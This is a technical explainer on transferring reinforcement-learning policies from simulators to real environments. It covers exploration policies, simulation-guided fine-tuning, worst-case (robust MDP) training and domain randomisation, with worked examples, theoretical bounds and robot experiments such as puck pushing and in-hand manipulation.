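The agent discovers the error only if it continues at every step of an episode. The table gives the average number of episodes before this first happens. In the third column, the agent follows the simulator's best policy but acts at random in 10% of steps, so it continues with probability 0.05 at each step.

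| Choices in a row | Random actions | Simulator's policy with 10% random actions | Policy that always continues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32 | 3.2 million | 1 |
| 10 | 1,024 | about 10¹³ | 1 |
| 20 | about 1 million | about 10²⁶ | 1 |

Starting from the simulator's policy makes the search much slower than acting completely at random, because that policy nearly always quits. An agent that learns from scratch has a similar problem if it usually takes the action that looks best so far. Almost all its early rewards come from quitting, so it soon learns to quit.

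An exploration policy trained to reach the last step always continues. In the simulator, continuing earns half as much as quitting, so ordinary training would discard the policy. In reality, every episode tests the transition that the simulator gets wrong. After 20 episodes, the agent will have succeeded about 15 times instead of the predicted 5.

The formal lower bounds use a similar lock with two possible real environments. At the last step, their probabilities differ from the simulator's by ε_sim in opposite directions. A learner that explores by adding random actions to the simulator's policy needs on the order of 2^H real episodes. With fewer, its final policy is at least ε_sim/32 worse than the best one in at least one of the two environments, however it analyses the data. A learner that has no simulator and adds random actions to its own current policy needs on the order of 2^(H/2)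 real episodes.

These bounds apply only to simple ways of exploring. Other algorithms need only a polynomial number of episodes even without a simulator, but they rely on heavy computation or carefully directed exploration, which practitioners rarely use. The exponential saving over simple methods is therefore consistent with Qu and colleagues' finding that a close simulator may save no more than a constant factor over the best methods for learning from scratch.

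### Why exploring tolerates more error

Suppose every transition distribution in the simulator is within total variation distance ε_sim of the real one. The probability that a policy reaches a given set of states at a given step then differs between the two environments by at most Hε_sim, where H is the horizon. If H = 20 and ε_sim = 0.01, the difference is at most 0.2, so an exploration policy that reaches those states in 50% of simulated episodes will reach them in at least 30% of real ones. The learner needs at most 1.7 times as many episodes to get the same amount of data from those states, and the data come from the real environment's transitions.

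With the same numbers, the simulation lemma allows a loss of up to 8 points out of 20 for the simulator's best policy, and running that policy for more episodes doesn't reduce the loss. When the simulator is used to learn how to explore, its error slows exploration but doesn't have to limit how good the final policy is.

The tolerance has limits. Suppose a lock has 20 choices and, in reality, each attempt to continue has a 10% chance of failing and ending the episode. The exploration policy would still reach the last choice in about 14% of episodes. If half the attempts failed, it would get there about once in 500,000 episodes, too rarely to learn anything.

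### From exploration to a task policy

The algorithm has four steps:

1. For each step h of an episode, train a set of policies in the simulator that together reach as wide a range of situations as possible at that step.
2. In reality, pick a step h and one of its policies at random. Run the policy up to step h, then act at random until the episode ends. Use half of the real episodes for this.
3. Fit a value function to the real data and derive a policy from it.
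4. Run this policy for a quarter of the real episodes and the simulator's best policy for the remaining quarter. Keep the one that earns more.

The fit in step 3 starts at the end of the episode and works backwards. At each step h, the learner chooses the function f_h that minimises

Σ ( f_h(s, a) − r − max over a′ of f_{h+1}(s′, a′) )²,

where the sum runs over the recorded transitions. The value of an action should equal its immediate reward r plus the best value available in the next state s′. In the lock, the data show that continuing at the last step is worth 0.75. The fit carries this value back one step at a time until it reaches the first step, where it exceeds the 0.5 for quitting.

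If exploration fails, the real episodes are wasted, but step 4 makes it unlikely that the robot will end up with a policy much worse than the one from the simulator.

Step 2 includes random actions because actions that are identical in the simulator may differ in reality. Suppose a door has four buttons. In the simulator, the first never opens the door and the other three each open it half the time. A policy that presses only the first and fourth buttons covers every difference between the buttons in the simulator. If the second button opens the real door slightly more often than the others, no amount of data from this policy will reveal it. Wagenmaker and colleagues use an example of this form to prove that covering the simulator's features isn't enough.

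### What low rank means

Covering every state would be hopeless in a large environment, so the guarantee assumes that both environments are low-rank. This means that next-state probabilities have the form

P_h(s′ | s, a) = φ(s, a) · μ_h(s′),

where φ(s, a) is a list of d numbers, the features of the state and action, and μ_h(s′) is a list of d numbers for the next state. The dot means that the two lists are multiplied entry by entry and the results added up. In the simplest case, there are d basic distributions over next states, and φ gives the weight of each. For example, a website might have a million pages but only ten kinds of visitor behaviour. Every combination of page and recommendation then leads to some mixture of the same ten distributions.

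The exploration policies have to cover d features instead of a million pages. The learner has access to the simulator's features but not to those of the real environment, which may be different.

Low rank is a strong assumption. If every state leads to a different place, as on a grid without randomness, d is as large as the number of states. In Jiang's wall example, exploration policies would still have to test the segments one by one. However, Wagenmaker and colleagues cite evidence that low-rank models can describe many common test problems.

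The guarantee also requires

ε_sim ≤ λ / (64dHA³),

where A is the number of actions. The number λ measures how strongly a policy can activate the combination of features that is hardest to reach in the simulator. If some combination is out of reach, λ is 0 and the guarantee doesn't apply.

When the condition holds, the algorithm finds a policy within ε of the best real one after about

d²H¹⁶/ε⁸

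real episodes, up to constants and logarithmic factors. The limit on ε_sim doesn't depend on ε, so with enough data the learner can get as close to the best policy as it likes without a better simulator.

The number is polynomial because the random actions only have to cover a few steps. Under the condition, any policy has only a small chance at each step of entering a real state that the exploration policies rarely reach. If that chance is 10%, the chance of three such steps in a row is 0.1%, which the learner can ignore. In all other cases, the policy passed through a well-explored state within the last three steps. With two actions to choose from, three random choices match the policy's choices one time in eight. The time random search takes still grows exponentially with the number of steps it has to cover, but that number grows only with the logarithm of the required accuracy.

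### How much the theorem promises

The bound is extremely loose. Doubling the horizon multiplies it by 65,536, and halving ε multiplies it by 256. If ε = 0.1 and we ignore d and the constants, the bound is smaller than 2^H only for horizons above 140, where both numbers exceed 10⁴².

The condition on the simulator is also very strict. In the formal version of the lock, d is 4, A is 2 and λ is 1/4, so ε_sim can be at most 1/(8,192H). For a horizon of 20, this limit is about 6 in a million, and it applies to every state and action. In the lock with probabilities of 1/4 and 3/4, ε_sim is 0.5, roughly 80,000 times the limit. Exploration policies still solve that lock easily because the simulator's only error is in the last transition. Wagenmaker and colleagues leave open whether the condition is necessary.

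A simulator this accurate hardly needs help. By the simulation lemma, the condition limits the loss from direct transfer to

2H²ε_sim ≤ Hλ / (32dA³).

Since λ can't exceed 1/d, this is less than 0.1% of the highest possible total reward whenever there are at least two features and two actions. The theorem shows that simple methods can remove this small remaining loss without an exponential number of episodes. Experiments provide the evidence that exploration policies can rescue a transfer that has failed badly.

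### Touching a ball, hammering a nail and pushing a puck

For robots, Wagenmaker and colleagues train a group of policies in simulation together with a discriminator, a network that predicts which policy produced a given state. Each policy receives the task's reward plus a bonus equal to the logarithm of the probability that the discriminator assigns to the correct policy. With 15 policies, the bonus rises from −2.7 when the discriminator gives them all equal probability to 0 when it gives the correct one a probability of 1. The policies therefore learn to behave differently from one another while staying close to the task. In the real world, the data they collect go to soft actor-critic, a standard learning algorithm that reuses old experience.

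The first two robot tests used an altered simulator in place of the real world. In one, an arm had to touch a small hanging ball with a chopstick and earned a reward only for succeeding. The altered simulator had different limits on the arm's movements and twice as many commands per second. The policy from the original simulator never touched the ball, so the learner that relied on its data learned nothing. Some of the exploration policies occasionally hit the ball, and the learner that used their data solved the task. Policies trained only to differ from one another, without the task's reward, were much less useful.

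In the other test, an arm hammered a nail whose position and stiffness were well outside the range used in training. Here, fine-tuning could improve the simulator's policy, but more slowly than with exploration data and to a much lower success rate.

The real-world test used a Franka Panda arm, which had to push a puck 7.5 centimetres wide from the centre of a table to the edge without pushing it off. The policy trained in simulation failed, even though its training had covered a range of table frictions. The team trained 15 exploration policies in about three hours of simulation and then fine-tuned on the real arm for about 90 minutes. Each attempt took up to 5.6 seconds, so there was time for several hundred.

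The arm learned the task in all six runs with the exploration policies and in none of the six with direct transfer and fine-tuning. If the two methods were equally good, six successes and six failures would separate completely by method only about once in 460 times. Training from scratch did worse than either. The exploration policies pushed the puck more successfully, so they collected more data about the part of the task that mattered.

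However, the fine-tuning in this comparison may have been weaker than it needed to be. The team used the default settings of a standard software library, and As and colleagues later found that common defaults can make a robot unlearn its policy if the actor changes too quickly. The puck task also penalised distance from the goal at every step, so even failed pushes gave the learner some information. Slower updates to the actor might have let some of the six failed runs succeed. They would have helped less with the hanging ball, where the transferred policy never earned a reward.

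### Using simulated values as a guide

Yin, Westenbroek and colleagues (2025), in *Rapidly Adapting Policies to the Real World via Simulation-Guided Fine-Tuning*, also had a robot push a puck, but they guided its exploration with the simulator's value function. They replace the reward r(s) with

r(s) + γV_sim(s′) − V_sim(s),

where V_sim(s) is the value of state s in the simulator and γ is the discount factor. The robot earns a reward for every move to a state that the simulator rates more highly, such as lifting a hammer above a nail. It plans only one to four steps ahead and relies on V_sim for everything after that.

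This works if the simulator correctly shows which states to aim for, even if the actions needed to reach them differ in the real environment. For instance, a pendulum with unexpected friction needs a different motor torque, but the best way to swing it may be the same. Yin and colleagues require that in every real state, some action does at least as well as V_sim predicts. If Δ is the largest difference between V_sim and the best real value, looking k steps ahead with an accurate model then gives a loss of at most about γ^k Δ. An earlier bound without this requirement was γ^k Δ/(1 − γ^k). With γ = 0.99 and k = 4, the new bound is about Δ and the old one is about 24Δ.

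Unlike exploration policies, this method still relies on the simulator's value estimates. In the combination lock, V_sim is highest for quitting immediately, and a robot that looks four steps ahead would never discover that another option is better.

The team tested the method on hammering, inserting a table leg, and pushing a puck, a towel and a soft ball. The simulator represented the towel and the ball as rigid pucks. Policies transferred without real-world training did poorly on all five tasks. With the method, the robot reached 100% success at hammering and pushing within an hour, and 70% at insertion within two hours. Ordinary fine-tuning was slower and less successful. Yin and colleagues didn't compare their method with exploration policies, so it isn't clear which is better for pushing a puck. Their method also needs a dense reward, which is hard to compute from raw images, and tuning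 it for the real robot took a lot of time.

### The cost of exploring

Exploration policies deliberately visit situations that a good policy would avoid, and the algorithm then adds random actions. This is acceptable for a puck on a table but could be dangerous for a walking robot or a car. Exploring also reduces reward if the simulator turns out to be right. In the lock, each exploratory episode would then earn 0.25 instead of 0.5, so 20 of them would earn 5 points less in total.

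Parikh and colleagues prove a lower limit on the expected loss from detecting a change that affects only actions the current policy never takes. Suppose an operator wants a 90% chance of detecting such a change and a 5% chance of a false alarm. Even if nothing has changed, the operator must then have at least an 85% chance of trying one or more of those actions, so the expected loss is at least 85% of the loss from one try. A limit on expected loss therefore also limits detection. If each try causes a loss of at least 10 and the total expected loss can be at most 5, the chance of detection can be at most 50 percentage points higher than the chance of a false alarm.

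In their vending-machine simulation, stocking mistakes were expensive. When demand had risen at many machines in a way that ordinary sales didn't reveal, budgeted experiments typically earned 72% more than the original simulator's policy. Recalibrating from ordinary sales earned 51% more, and two methods of unrestricted exploration earned 35% and 50% more. When nothing had changed, the budgeted experiments usually lost about 2%, while one method of unrestricted exploration lost 16% to 30% and the other lost 87% to 96%.

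The simulator helped the operator decide whether an experiment was worth running. But choosing experiments at random worked as well as choosing those with the highest simulated gain, probably because trying a different order at a vending machine takes a single action. In the combination lock, the informative action comes after a long series of correct choices, so a policy trained in the simulator can save far more real trials.

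## Training for the worst case when the test environment cannot be accessed

Exploration policies have to run on the real robot, and the repair algorithm learns that a doorway is impassable by getting stuck in it. Li and colleagues object that methods like these are unusable when a trial could kill someone. A hospital can't give patients the wrong drug to find out where its simulator is wrong, and a self-driving car can't learn about braking distances by crashing. In such cases, all the learning has to happen in the simulator.

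Their alternative is to assume that the test environment lies somewhere in a known set around the simulator, and to look for the policy whose worst value over that set is highest. This is called a robust MDP. In symbols, the learner solves

max over π of min over P in 𝒫 of V_P(π),

where 𝒫 contains every set of transition probabilities that the designer considers possible. The differences between these and the simulator's probabilities form the perturbation set.

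The problem can be read as a game against an imaginary opponent, usually called nature. The agent picks a policy, and nature then picks the environment in 𝒫 where that policy does worst. If the test environment is in 𝒫, the policy's value there is at least its worst-case value.

Training for the worst case protects only against simulators that are too optimistic. In the combination lock, the simulator underestimates the reward for continuing to the end. The worst case in a set around that simulator can't be better than the simulator's estimate, so the robust policy still quits at once.

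### The worst-case update

Ordinary planning works backwards from the end of an episode, adding each action's immediate reward to the average value of the next state. Nilim and El Ghaoui (2005), in *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, and, independently, Iyengar (2005) replaced the average with the lowest average that the set allows:

V_h(s) = max over a of [ r(s, a) + min over p in 𝒫(s, a) of Σ p(s′) V_{h+1}(s′) ].

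Here h is the step, 𝒫(s, a) is the set of possible next-state distributions for state s and action a, and the sum runs over all next states s′.

Suppose a program has to choose between two drugs. A patient who is well at the next step has a value of 10, a stable patient 6 and a critical one 0. Neither drug brings an immediate reward. The new drug looks better in the simulator, but its simulated effects are less certain, so the designer allows them to be wrong by a total variation distance of up to 0.15, compared with 0.02 for the established drug.

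| Drug | Well | Stable | Critical | Simulated average | Worst average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New | 50% | 40% | 10% | 7.4 | 5.9 |
| Established | 25% | 75% | 0% | 7.0 | 6.8 |

The worst case shifts as much probability as allowed from the most valuable outcome to the least valuable one. For the new drug, this moves 15% of patients from well to critical, which lowers the expected value by 0.15 × 10 = 1.5. For the established drug, the reduction is 0.2. The program therefore chooses the established drug and uses its worst-case value, 6.8, as the value of this state when calculating the preceding step.

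If both drugs had the same limit, both would lose the same amount and the new one would still look better. The delivery robot has the same problem. If the designer assumes that it might fall off the track with the same small probability at either speed, driving fast still looks better at every step, and the robust policy is the same as the simulator's. Robust training helps only if the designer allows for a higher probability of falling when the robot drives fast.

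Calculating the worst case takes little computation. *Robust dynamic programming* (Iyengar, 2002), an earlier version of the 2005 paper, shows that for total variation sets the calculation requires little more than sorting the next states by value. Nilim and El Ghaoui conclude in *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices* that robustness comes "at practically no extra computing cost".

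### When errors are linked

The update takes little computation because the worst distribution can be chosen separately for each state and action. This independence is called rectangularity. Iyengar warns that it is "not always appropriate", and it often isn't for robots, because one wrong number in a simulator can affect many transitions.

Suppose a robot has to climb a ramp, which needs grip, and then slide a crate, which is easier on a slippery floor. The designer doesn't know the friction. At the lowest plausible friction, the robot climbs the ramp 60% of the time and always slides the crate. At the highest, it always climbs the ramp and slides the crate 60% of the time. It therefore completes the task 60% of the time at either extreme, and slightly more often in between. But the worst-case update assumes a slippery ramp and a sticky floor together, which gives 60% of 60%, or 36%. If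 another route works half the time, the robot will take it, although the ramp is better at every possible friction.

The guarantee still holds in such cases, because allowing more combinations of errors can only lower the worst-case value. The drawback is that the policy is trained for combinations that can't occur.

Without independence, the problem becomes much harder. Grand-Clément's introduction to the field, *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026), shows that even finding the worst-case value of one fixed policy can be NP-hard, which means no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. There may also be no single policy that is best for every distribution of starting states.

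The best policy may even need memory. In an example equivalent to one of Grand-Clément's, a robot can press either of two buttons. One always works and the other never does, but the robot doesn't know which is which. A policy without memory can do no better than press at random. A policy with memory can try one button, see whether it works, and choose correctly from then on. With a discount factor of 0.9, the worst-case value is 2.4 without memory and 4.3 with it. The worst-case update considers the buttons separately, so it allows for both being broken and gives a value of 0.

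Some models assume partial independence between states. *Robust Markov Decision Process* (2018) lets many states depend on a few shared factors that vary independently of each other, and the best robust policy can still be computed efficiently. But full independence between states remains the usual assumption, as in *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025).

### Li and colleagues' method

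The worst-case update requires the simulator's transition probabilities, but many simulators only produce samples. Li and colleagues therefore estimate the probabilities first:

1. For every state and action, draw N next states from the simulator.
2. Use the observed frequencies to build an empirical model.
3. Work out the perturbation set around this model.
4. Solve the zero-sum game between the agent and nature, and return the agent's policy.

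In a zero-sum game, one player's gain is the other's loss. The solution is a Nash equilibrium, a pair of choices that neither player can improve on alone. If nature can perturb each state and action separately, the worst-case update finds this equilibrium. The method also allows linked perturbations, as long as another algorithm can solve the game. For instance, if nature has to add the same perturbation everywhere, Li and colleagues treat this as a game in which nature can't see the agent's state, and use counterfactual regret minimisation, an algorithm for games with hidden information. This algorithm needs a tree of all possible histories, which quickly becomes very large.

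Sampling introduces a complication, because the learner calculates the perturbation set around its estimate and not around the simulator itself. If a tiny error in the estimate could change the set a lot, the policy would be prepared for the wrong perturbations. Li and colleagues rule this out with a Lipschitz condition. For two transition functions P and P′, every perturbation σ allowed around P must have a counterpart σ′ allowed around P′ such that, for every state and action,

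‖σ(s, a) − σ′(s, a)‖₁ ≤ λ ‖P(s, a) − P′(s, a)‖₁,

where ‖·‖₁ is the sum of absolute values and λ is a constant. A perturbation set that doesn't depend on P has λ = 0, and a limit on total variation distance has λ = 2.

A rule that seems harmless can violate this condition. Suppose nature may shift up to 10% of the probability, but only to outcomes possible in the simulator. If a crash has a one-in-a-million chance in the simulator, nature can raise it to about 10%. But a learner that draws 1,000 samples will almost certainly see no crash, so its set will contain no crashes.

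Under the condition, the policy's worst-case value is within ε of the best possible with probability at least 1 − δ if

N ≥ 8(1 + λ)² H⁴ D ln(8SA/δ) / ε²,

where S and A are the numbers of states and actions and D is the largest number of states at any one step. As in Jiang's proof, the same place at two different steps counts as two states. The total number of samples is N for each of the SA pairs.

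Li and colleagues prove smaller bounds for the case where the limit on total variation distance applies to each pair separately. The table is for a horizon of 10, 100 states at each step, ten actions, a permitted loss of 1 out of 10 and 95% confidence. The last column is for a simulator that produces a million samples a second.

| Perturbation set | Samples per pair | Total time |
|---|---|---|
| Any set with λ = 2 | 1 billion | 4 months |
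| Total variation up to 0.01, separately for each pair | 126 million | 2 weeks |
| Total variation up to 0.0006, separately for each pair | 18 million | 2 days |

All of these samples come from the simulator, so the robot never has to move. But the case that needs the fewest samples, where the error limit is at most ε/(16H²), is also the least useful. By the simulation lemma, the simulator's ordinary best policy then loses at most ε/8 anywhere in the set, so a designer who could justify such a small set wouldn't need robust training.

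*Improved Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with KL Uncertainty Sets* (2026) finds a similar pattern for sets that limit the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, another measure of how much two distributions differ. When the set is small enough, learning a robust policy takes about as many samples as learning an ordinary one.

### A state that ordinary training never visits

Li and colleagues tested their method on an environment with five states. From the first state, the agent chooses between two actions, which lead to four other states with different rewards. In the simulator, the first action is best and earns 0.5. In the test environment, each action can lead, with probability up to u, to a state it never leads to in the simulator. When u exceeds 0.02, the second action has the higher worst-case value.

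This switch would occur if, for example, the first action earned 0.5 normally but nothing when nature diverted it, while the second earned 0.49 whether or not nature diverted it. The first action's worst-case value would then be 0.5(1 − u), which equals the second's at u = 0.02.

They compared four methods, each with 20,000 samples from the simulator, for values of u between 0.001 and 0.5:

| Method | How it collects data | Prepares for the worst case | Finds the robust policy when u is large |
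|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary planning | 2,000 samples of every state and action | No | No |
| Li and colleagues' method | 2,000 samples of every state and action | Yes | Yes |
| Robust Q-learning | Whole episodes | Yes | No |
| Robust SARSA | Whole episodes | Yes | No |

Robust Q-learning and robust SARSA are standard trial-and-error algorithms with a worst-case step added. They fail because no episode in the simulator reaches the state where nature can send the learner after the second action. With the rewards above, a learner that assumed this unknown state had zero value would value the second action at 0.49(1 − u) and would prefer the first action however large u was. Sampling every state directly avoids the problem because the learner can start in a state that no policy reaches.

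The example is constructed so that the two episode-based methods fail, so their failure is little evidence of how often this happens in larger environments. But many simulators do underestimate the probability of the states that matter for safety. In the delivery robot's simulator, for example, a learner that runs only whole episodes would never find out that being off the track earns no reward.

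In a second test, Li and colleagues drew the perturbation at random from the allowed range instead of using the worst one. For large ranges, the robust policy still earned more on average than the simulator's best policy. With the rewards above, this would happen once u exceeded 0.04, since the average perturbation is half the maximum. Training for the worst case can therefore help even when the worst case doesn't happen, provided that the differences between the simulator and the test environment mostly lower the reward.

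### How large should the set be?

Li and colleagues assume that the set of environments is given. The choice of set matters because a policy that is safe throughout the set has no guarantee of safety outside it, while a set large enough to contain every conceivable environment may leave the agent with nothing worth doing.

The delivery robot example illustrates both risks. Suppose the designer trusts the simulator about slow driving but allows for some chance of falling off at each fast step, where the true chance is 0.001. The table shows the resulting robust policy's value over 100 steps on the real track, first with the usual reward of 0.99 for a slow step and then with a reward of 0.5.

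| Highest chance of a fall that the designer allows for | Real value, slow step earns 0.99 | Real value, slow step earns 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 95.2 | 95.2 |
| 0.001 | 99.1 | 95.2 |
| 0.02 | 99.0 | 66.9 |
| 0.1 | 99.0 | 53.5 |

When slow driving is almost as good as fast driving, too much caution loses almost nothing and too little loses about 4 points. When slow driving earns only half as much, the robot should always drive fast, and overestimating the danger a hundredfold loses more than 40 points. The designer therefore can't tell whether it is safer to overestimate or underestimate the danger without knowing how much the cautious alternative sacrifices, but can at least calculate that in the simulator.

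One way to choose the size is to use data. Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem (2010), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, take a record of past behaviour and construct a region that contains the true probabilities with a chosen level of confidence. As Grand-Clément notes, the worst-case guarantee then holds with at least that probability. Iyengar gives a simple formula for one state and action. With n observations, the set contains every distribution p whose KL divergence from the observed frequencies is at most

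c / (2n),

where c comes from a standard statistical table. For three possible outcomes and 95% confidence, c is 6.0. After 100 observations, the set reaches to a total variation distance of at most 0.12, and after 1,000 observations to at most 0.04.

The 95% confidence level applies to each pair separately. With 10,000 pairs, about 500 of the true distributions would lie outside their sets, so a guarantee for the whole environment needs much higher confidence for each pair.

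More importantly, the observations have to come from the test environment. A million samples from the simulator would produce a very small set around the simulator, even if the test environment was far from it. Li and colleagues' objection applies to experiments, but not to existing records. A hospital that can't experiment on its patients still knows how earlier patients responded to the drugs they were given. For a drug that nobody has taken, the designer has to rely on judgement.

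The shape of the set matters as well as its size. Iyengar's KL sets give no probability to an outcome that is missing from the data, so a set built from the delivery robot's simulator would contain no falls, however large the designer made it. Nilim and El Ghaoui also describe sets that measure the divergence in the opposite direction, and these allow unseen outcomes. They advise against giving each probability its own interval, which they say represents statistical uncertainty poorly and leads to very conservative policies.

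A very large KL set has the opposite problem. *Improved Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with KL Uncertainty Sets* shows that above a certain size, the agent plans only for the worst path. Nature can then make any possible outcome certain, so the simulator's probabilities no longer matter. If the least likely outcome has a probability of 1%, this happens at a divergence of 4.6.

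### Robust policies for larger problems

Li and colleagues' method needs samples of every state and action, which are impossible to collect for a robot with cameras and a dozen joints. *ADARL* (2025) points out that most robust methods assume the worst case is easy to calculate. This is reasonable for a small table of states, but the calculation takes a lot of computation when the set of states is continuous.

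*Online Robust Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* (2025) uses a neural network to approximate the worst-case transitions and learns from whole episodes. Policies trained with a small total variation limit did badly when the environment changed. Limits of about 0.4 to 0.6 worked best, and a larger network for approximating the worst case also helped. These limits are surprisingly large, since they allow about half the probability to be redirected at every step. The paper found the best range by testing policies in the changed environments, which a designer without access to the test environment cannot do.

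*Post-Hoc Robustness for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds robustness to a policy after ordinary training and needs no test data to choose the robustness radius. The experimenters start with a radius of 0.01 and raise it until performance in the unperturbed environment collapses. They then tighten a separate threshold, which keeps the agent from relying on its model where the model has little data, and repeat the process until the policy gains no more robustness. This procedure finds how cautious the policy can be while still performing well in the unperturbed environment, but no test in the simulator can show whether that is cautious enough for the real environment.

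Another approach puts the set around the estimated values of actions instead of the transition probabilities. *Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares several shapes for this set, using recorded data. The simplest, a box, gives each action its own range, so the worst case can give every action its lowest value at the same time. An ellipsoid accounts for how the errors in different actions are related, and its size is set to cover a chosen share of the plausible values. The ellipsoid addresses part of the difficulty that the ramp and the crate illustrate, but only among the actions in one state. The plausible values are still based only on what was recorded.

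Engineers can also train an opponent instead of defining a set. In robust adversarial reinforcement learning, introduced in 2017, a second network learns to disturb the agent while the agent learns to cope. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports that simulated walkers trained this way keep their centre of gravity lower. The method suits continuous control, where calculating the exact worst case is impractical, but it provides no formal guarantee because the opponent may fail to find the worst disturbance. Engineers also still have to decide how strong the disturbances can be.

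## Training on many simulators, and what none of them contains

Robust training prepares a policy for the worst environment in a set. Domain randomisation also starts from a set of environments, but it prepares the policy for the average one. At the start of each training episode, the simulator draws new values for whatever the engineers don't know exactly, such as masses, friction, motor delays or the colours in the camera images. If the policy copes with thousands of these variations, the real robot may be just one more. In symbols, training looks for

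max over π of the average over ξ of V_ξ(π),

where ξ is one draw of all the varied quantities and V_ξ(π) is the value of policy π in the simulator with those settings.

Suppose the designer of the delivery robot draws the chance of a fall at each fast step from the range 0 to 0.002. Worst-case training prepares the robot for a chance of 0.002, while domain randomisation prepares it for roughly the average, 0.001, which happens to be the real track's value. Domain randomisation is also easy to add to existing training, because it only changes the simulator's settings between episodes. *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization* (Fickinger, Bendahi and Russell, 2025) describes it as one of the most widely used ways to reduce the gap.

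However, a policy that does well in 99 simulators and fails in the hundredth still has a good average, and the real robot may resemble the hundredth. *SPiDR* (2025) similarly points out that a policy may respect a safety limit on average over the simulators and still exceed it on the real robot.

### A puck and 95 unknown quantities

Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2017), in *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization*, trained a seven-jointed Fetch arm to push a puck to within 7 centimetres of a random target. They hardly calibrated the simulator, and the simulated and real arms moved quite differently when given the same commands. Instead, they varied 95 quantities, including these:

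| Quantity | Range in training |
|---|---|
| Mass of each part of the arm | 0.25 to 4 times the default |
| Damping of each joint | 0.2 to 20 times the default |
| Strength of the joint controller's response | 0.5 to 2 times the default |
| Mass of the puck (really about 0.2 kg) | 0.1 to 0.4 kg |
| Friction coefficient of the puck | 0.1 to 5 |
| Height of the table | 73 to 77 cm |
| Average extra delay between actions | 1 to 8 milliseconds, added to 40 |

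Masses and friction stayed the same throughout an episode, while the delay and the sensor noise changed at every step.

The reward depended only on whether the puck was at the target, so early in training almost every episode failed. The algorithm learned more from these failures by replaying many of them as if the puck's final position had been the target. During training, the network that estimated future reward also received the true masses and friction coefficients. The policy had to work without them because nobody could supply them on the real arm.

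Training took about eight hours on a cluster of 100 processor cores. The team then tested four policies on the real arm without further learning. The simulated results come from randomised simulators.

| Policy | Success in simulation | Success on the real arm | Real trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network with memory | 91% | 89% | 28 |
| Network that receives the last eight states and actions | 87% | 70% | 20 |
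| Network that receives only the current state | 83% | 67% | 12 |
| The same, trained without randomisation | 51% | 0% | 10 |

With so few trials, the network with memory may have come out ahead partly by luck, but the difference between any of the randomised policies and the last one is too large for luck to explain.

Peng and colleagues also retrained the network that had memory, each time holding one quantity fixed. Success on the real arm fell to 64% with fixed masses for the arm's parts, 48% with fixed puck friction, 29% with a fixed delay and 25% without sensor noise. Varying a delay of a few milliseconds therefore mattered at least as much as varying friction over a fifty-fold range. An engineer who varied only the obvious physical quantities would probably have missed the importance of the delay.

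Finally, they stuck a packet of crisps to the bottom of the puck, and the arm still succeeded in 91% of trials. The simulator contained no crisps, but the packet mainly reduced friction, and training had covered low friction.

### Identifying the environment while acting

Memory helps because many of the unknown quantities stay the same for a whole episode. If the first push moves the puck less far than usual, the puck is probably heavy or the table rough, and the next push should be harder. A policy that receives only the current state can't adjust in this way, so it has to use a compromise that works tolerably for every puck. The robot with two buttons, only one of which worked, needed memory for the same reason.

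Andrychowicz, Baker and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation*, looked for this kind of adaptation in a five-fingered robot hand. The hand had to turn a block to one orientation after another, up to 50 times in a row, without dropping it. Its policy had trained entirely in simulation, with randomised block sizes, masses, friction and gravity. After five seconds of simulated handling, the activations in the policy's memory layer predicted whether the block was larger or smaller than average in 80% of cases, although nobody had trained the network to estimate size.

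On the real hand, the policy with memory managed a median of 13 turns in ten trials, compared with 3.5 for a policy without memory. The researchers ran these tests at different times on a hand that often broke, so its condition may explain some of the difference. They compared kinds of randomisation more carefully, by alternating the trials on the same hand:

| Training | Median number of turns on the real hand |
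|---|---|
| All randomisation | 13 |
| No observation noise | 8.5 |
| No variation in physical quantities | 2 |
| No added delays, motor slack or random pushes | 2 |
| No randomisation | 0 |

With randomisation, the policy needed about 100 years of simulated experience instead of three, which took 50 hours of computing instead of an hour and a half. The same policy still performed much better in simulation than in reality, managing a median of 50 turns in simulation.

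### Bounds on the remaining gap

Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer*, prove how much a policy can still lose. In their model, there are M simulators, and one of them matches the real environment exactly, but the learner doesn't know which. Training finds the policy with the best average value over all M, and this policy may use memory. They also assume that in every simulator, the agent can get from any state to any other in at most D steps on average. With a reward between 0 and 1 per step, the loss in the real environment is then at most on the order of

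D √(M³ H log(MH)).

The first part of the proof is a short argument about averages. Suppose some policy loses at most C in each of the M simulators. Its average loss is then at most C. The policy from domain randomisation has the best average value, so its average loss is also at most C. No loss can be negative, so its loss in any one simulator is at most MC. With ten simulators and C = 2, for example, the policy could lose nothing in nine of them and 20 in the tenth, which could be the real environment.

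The remaining step is to find a policy with a small C. If the simulators differ clearly, the policy can first try the actions whose results distinguish them, rule out the simulators that don't fit, and then act optimally for the one that is left. If some are nearly identical, the policy may never find out which is right. For this case, Chen and colleagues use methods for learning while acting, which lose little because a policy that confuses two nearly identical environments still performs almost as well.

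| Set of simulators | How the loss can grow with the horizon H |
|---|---|
| Finite, all clearly different | log³ H |
| Finite, some possibly similar | √H, apart from logarithms |
| Infinite, with a fair chance of drawing one close to reality | √H, apart from logarithms |
| Infinite, with almost no chance of drawing one close to reality | H |
| Some mistakes are irreversible | H |

Fickinger and colleagues tighten the bound in the first row to log H. Chen and colleagues show that for some sets of M simulators, every policy can lose on the order of √(DMH), so the square root in the second row is unavoidable. Even so, the total loss only doubles when an episode is four times as long, so the loss per step shrinks as episodes get longer.

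The last row applies to the delivery robot. It can't return to the track after a fall, so memory is useless if its first informative mistake is a fall.

The theorems explain why memory and variety help, but they don't predict how well a given robot will do. With ten simulators and D = 10, and ignoring constants, the bound is smaller than the highest possible reward only in episodes longer than about 1.7 million steps, while Peng and colleagues' real-world episodes had 200.

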